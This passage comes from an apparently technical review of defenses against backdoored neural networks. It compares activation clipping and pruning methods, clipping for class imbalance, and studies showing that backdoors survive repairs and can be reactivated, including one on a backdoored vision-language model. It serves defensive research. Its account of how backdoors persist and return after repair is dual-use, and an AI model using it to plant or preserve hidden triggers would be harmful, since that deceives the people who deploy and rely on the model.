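Clipping stops most backdoors that use a visible patch, while the chessboard backdoor often survives it with activations only slightly above normal. These results bear on three different claims:

- Every backdoor needs magnitude outliers.
- Ordinary poisoning usually produces outliers, and the network then relies on them to override the correct class.
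- Outliers appear alongside the backdoor, but the network would give the attacker's answer without them.

One backdoor with a high attack success rate that keeps every activation close to its clean range would refute the claim that every backdoor needs outliers. The chessboard backdoor probably meets both conditions.

The claim about ordinary poisoning needs two kinds of evidence. Measuring activations on clean and triggered images can show how often outliers appear, but showing that the network relies on them requires an experiment that lowers them. If the ASR stays high once the outliers are gone, they were a by-product in that network, though another network might still depend on them.

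### What observation, pruning and clipping can establish

Observations such as the correlation between channel bounds and trigger-activated change can't show whether large activations cause the override or result from it. For example, a late channel that responds to wheels may have a high activation only because earlier channels have already pushed the network toward "truck".

Pruning changes the network, so a fall in ASR shows that the backdoor depended on the pruned channels. But pruning removes a channel's normal activation as well as its unusually high values. Suppose a truck channel never goes above 4 on clean images, the trigger raises it to 10, and the dog score is 3.5. Pruning the channel reduces the truck score to 0, and the network predicts "dog". Limiting the channel to 4 instead leaves truck ahead, 4 to 3.5, so the backdoor needed the channel but not the activation above its clean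 range. If the dog score had been 6, the backdoor would have needed that excess, and the limit would also have restored the right answer.

Pruning one channel at a time can also miss a cause. If two channels each add 10 to the truck score and the dog score is 6, truck still wins when either channel is pruned, although the two together cause the override. The sensitivity measure that Zheng and colleagues use to define backdoor neurons has this weakness.

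The most direct test of whether outliers matter would be to clip activations at the top of the clean range, which would remove only the excess. MM-BM and MMAC are less direct because they lower the bounds until accuracy on clean images begins to fall. Still, most images with a BadNets patch are classified correctly again after clipping, which would be unlikely if clipping had only damaged the network. UNIT's starting limits are closer to the direct test because few clean values lie above them, and they probably caused most of UNIT's effect on the blended attack. This is good evidence that the network relied on unusually high activations.

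A fuller experiment would test whether the suspected part of the network is enough by itself to produce the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* runs this test on weights. It splits the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights into its main directions and compares them with those from fine-tuning on clean data. For six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, most directions were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing the unusual directions reduced the ASR to zero. Keeping only those directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor depended on both them and the rest of the update.

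The backdoored and clean updates had nearly the same singular values, which measure the size of the change along each direction, so the backdoor didn't need unusually large weight changes. It might still have produced large activations, because a change of ordinary size can have a large effect on an input closely aligned with it.

### Pruning the channels with the largest activations

If outliers carry the backdoor, an obvious repair is to prune the channels with the highest activations. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), on a traffic-sign classifier with a small square as the trigger. They summarized the activations in the last convolutional layer by the sum of their absolute values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and their maximum. The trigger raised the maximum most clearly, so they pruned neurons whose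 maximum was above a threshold.

They started the threshold at 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and lowered it while watching clean accuracy. At a threshold of 7, the attack success rate fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, the attack success rate was 42.99%, but clean accuracy fell to 91.38%.

The attack success rate was still high at the starting threshold. If neurons were selected by their response to triggered images, as the paper's reasoning implies, then removing only those that exceeded every clean activation did little to weaken the backdoor. The useful thresholds were about a fifth of the clean maximum, well within the range of values that clean images produce somewhere in the layer.

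Zheng and colleagues included this method in their comparison with EP and BNP. The table shows its results in percent, before and after pruning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ACC | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny ImageNet ACC | Tiny ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.86 → 92.12 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 61.36 → 53.13 | 97.38 → 90.39 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 → 93.67 | 93.89 → 6.67 | – | – |
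| Clean-label | 94.99 → 92.75 | 98.83 → 98.76 | 65.61 → 59.15 | 56.58 → 23.12 |
| WaNet | 94.11 → 93.48 | 99.67 → 99.74 | 61.47 → 42.01 | 99.98 → 99.84 |
| Blended | 94.17 → 86.99 | 99.62 → 99.77 | 62.85 → 56.33 | 99.83 → 99.85 |
| Refool | 94.24 → 91.19 | 98.40 → 98.47 | 53.26 → 46.84 | 80.61 → 81.19 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 → 88.37 | 97.91 → 88.48 | 61.40 → 54.81 | 98.28 → 86.97 |
| Sample-specific | – | – | 66.51 → 49.35 | 99.78 → 99.98 |

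The average ASR on CIFAR-10 is 84.56%, compared with 2.47% for EP and 3.22% for BNP on the same networks. A poor choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, pruning lowered clean accuracy by more than 19 points and hardly changed the ASR, so it removed channels that the network needed for clean images and missed those that the backdoor used.

The all-to-all backdoor is the exception. It wasn't easy to remove, since its ASR was still 86.22% after ANP and 60.76% after fine-tuning. In this network, the channels with the largest activations apparently did carry the backdoor. In the network where the same kind of patch had a single target class, removing the most active channels had no effect on the ASR. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

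### Size relative to a channel's own range

Channels don't all use the same scale, so ranking them by raw activation can be misleading. Suppose channel A reaches 30 on clean images and 31 with the trigger, while channel B reaches 0.5 on clean images and 5 with the trigger. A threshold of 20 prunes A and keeps B, even though the trigger raised A's maximum by only 3% and made B's ten times as large. If the next layer gives B a large enough weight, B can influence the answer more than A does.

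EP and BNP both account for each channel's scale. Zheng and colleagues plot an example of a backdoor neuron whose clean and triggered values are clearly separate, but all lie between about 0 and 1.

EP and BNP succeeded on networks where pruning by raw activation size failed, which suggests that a channel's own range on clean inputs is a better guide to which channels to prune. Their success doesn't show that the triggered values were far above that range, because neither method requires extreme values. The failure of maximum-activation pruning isn't evidence against clipping, because MM-BM and UNIT learn separate limits for each channel or neuron. They could limit B to 0.5 and leave A unchanged.

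### Large signals in networks without a backdoor

Clipping can also improve networks that nobody has attacked. Wang and colleagues developed a clipping method called Maximum-Margin Overfitting Mitigation (MMOM) for networks that favor some classes because the training set contained more examples of them. MMOM also addresses overtraining, where further training makes this bias worse.

MMOM minimizes

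C(Z) + λ M(Z),

where Z is the set of activation bounds, C(Z) is the clipped network's average classification loss on a small, balanced clean set, and M(Z) is the average of the largest margins found for each class. The margin term is the same as in MMAC. The other term differs, because MMAC preserves the original logits on clean images, and in a biased network those logits are part of the problem.

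They trained ResNet-32 networks on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the long-tailed versions, class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. In the step versions, half of the classes are common and half are rare. MMOM used 50 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced test sets before and after MMOM. The ratios compare the sizes of the most common and rarest classes.

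| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, 100 to 1 | 73.36 → 80.98 | 40.91 → 41.42 |
| Long-tailed, 10 to 1 | 87.80 → 88.43 | 59.16 → 59.60 |
| Step, 100 to 1 | 67.86 → 77.37 | 39.18 → 37.08 |
| Step, 10 to 1 | 86.12 → 88.21 | 53.08 → 54.46 |
| Balanced | 93.20 → 93.08 | 69.64 → 69.41 |

The accuracy gains are large on the most unbalanced CIFAR-10 sets and small elsewhere. Accuracy fell in one unbalanced case, where each of the 50 rare CIFAR-100 classes had only five training images and the network recognized almost none of them. Clipping can't add features the network never learned, and it reduced accuracy on the common classes.

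To test overtraining, Wang and colleagues trained a network on the most unbalanced long-tailed CIFAR-10 set for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200. Overall accuracy rose from 73.43% to 75.14%, but the two rarest classes did worse. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.84%.

MMOM's gain on long-tailed data does not show that large margins cause the bias in the way they are supposed to cause a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues removed the margin term by setting λ to zero, MMOM still reached 80.09% on the most unbalanced long-tailed set, compared with a best result of 80.80% in that test. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from fitting the bounds to balanced, labeled images. The margin term did help the rarest class at the expense of the most common one.

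MMAC works well against most of the backdoors, but it never improved accuracy on an unbalanced set by more than 0.01 points, because it preserves the biased logits. A patch trigger's effect lies partly above the activations needed to classify clean images, so MMAC can remove much of it without changing the logits of those images. This difference may distinguish backdoors from class imbalance better than the size of the margins does.

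A defender who looks only for unusual signals could mistake the effects of an unbalanced training set for a backdoor. In the most unbalanced long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the most common class supplies about 40% of the training images. If that class were truck, the wheel channel from the earlier BNP example would have a stored mean of about 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, compared with 0.6 and 2.06 for a balanced clean set. BNP would calculate a divergence of 0.30 for this harmless channel, not far below the trigger channel's 0.38. A detector that flags any extreme value would also flag clean language models that have massive activations.

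The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. Rejecting the model wastes a useful network and may lead to an unfair accusation against its supplier. Clipping is less harmful. MMOM lowered the accuracy of the balanced CIFAR-10 network by only 0.12 points, although MMAC lowered accuracy by about four points on networks without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest running MMDF and MMOM in parallel, since a defender may not know whether any overfitting is malicious.

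### Backdoor behavior that remains after a repair

The ASR measures only whether the original trigger still works. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks a little further on data that included a few triggered images. The backdoors returned, and after repair by ANP the ASR recovered by about 82% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning easier.

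Networks that Min and colleagues had repaired using the real trigger, with correct labels on the triggered images, also resisted relearning. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, their average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its repaired version, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

With ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the mixture was only somewhat closer to the backdoored network than to the repaired one. It stayed low with the real-trigger repair until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had stopped the trigger but left the weights too close to those that made it work.

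Min and colleagues used this result to design a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It calculates each weight update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network, so that the final weights end up farther from it. After the same retraining, the average ASR was at most 4.97% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that most of the repairs it tested, including ANP, did not last. PAM did better, except against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. BI-BAU, the method that paper proposes, had an average ASR of 12.48% after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

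Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remaining activity inside repaired networks. They selected the channels with the largest trigger-activated change in the backdoored network. For each layer, they then measured how similar these channels' responses to triggered images were in the backdoored and repaired networks. If this similarity is S and the similarity between the backdoored network and a clean one is C, the layer's score is

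(S − C)/(1 − C).

A score of 0 means that the repaired network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and a score of 1 means that its responses still match those of the backdoored network. With S = 0.8 and C = 0.4, the score is 0.67. The score averaged over all layers often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for a repair that resets the network's last layer, probably because the earlier channels still responded to the trigger but the new last layer no longer mapped their response to the target class.

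A channel can therefore respond strongly to a trigger without causing an override. Similarly, an unusual weight change does not necessarily cause the override. In the vision-language experiments, CLP and the three other repairs used for comparison kept at least 93% of the weight change along the unusual directions, measured by its squared size. Yet one of them, fine-pruning, reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.59% in an image-captioning test.

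Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested activation clipping. Clipping leaves every weight unchanged, so the backdoor would return if someone removed the bounds. Clipping also doesn't remove any part of the trigger's effect that lies below the bounds.

If the trigger is fixed, such as a sticker already on a road sign, and the user controls the network, it is reasonable to require only that a deployed repair stop that trigger. Min and colleagues say an attacker usually can't change a repaired network's weights. But users often fine-tune a network again, and if some of the new data comes from the same attacker, a few triggered images may be enough to restore the backdoor.

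The reply is also weaker against an attacker who can change the trigger. Both groups found that modified triggers often worked on repaired networks. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool ordinary networks too, so the success rate should be compared with the rate on networks that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested attackers who could see only the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 59.93% of the time on repaired networks and 56.98% on clean ones, so nearly all of that risk would have existed without the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 40.81% and 14.02%, so the repaired networks were much easier to attack.
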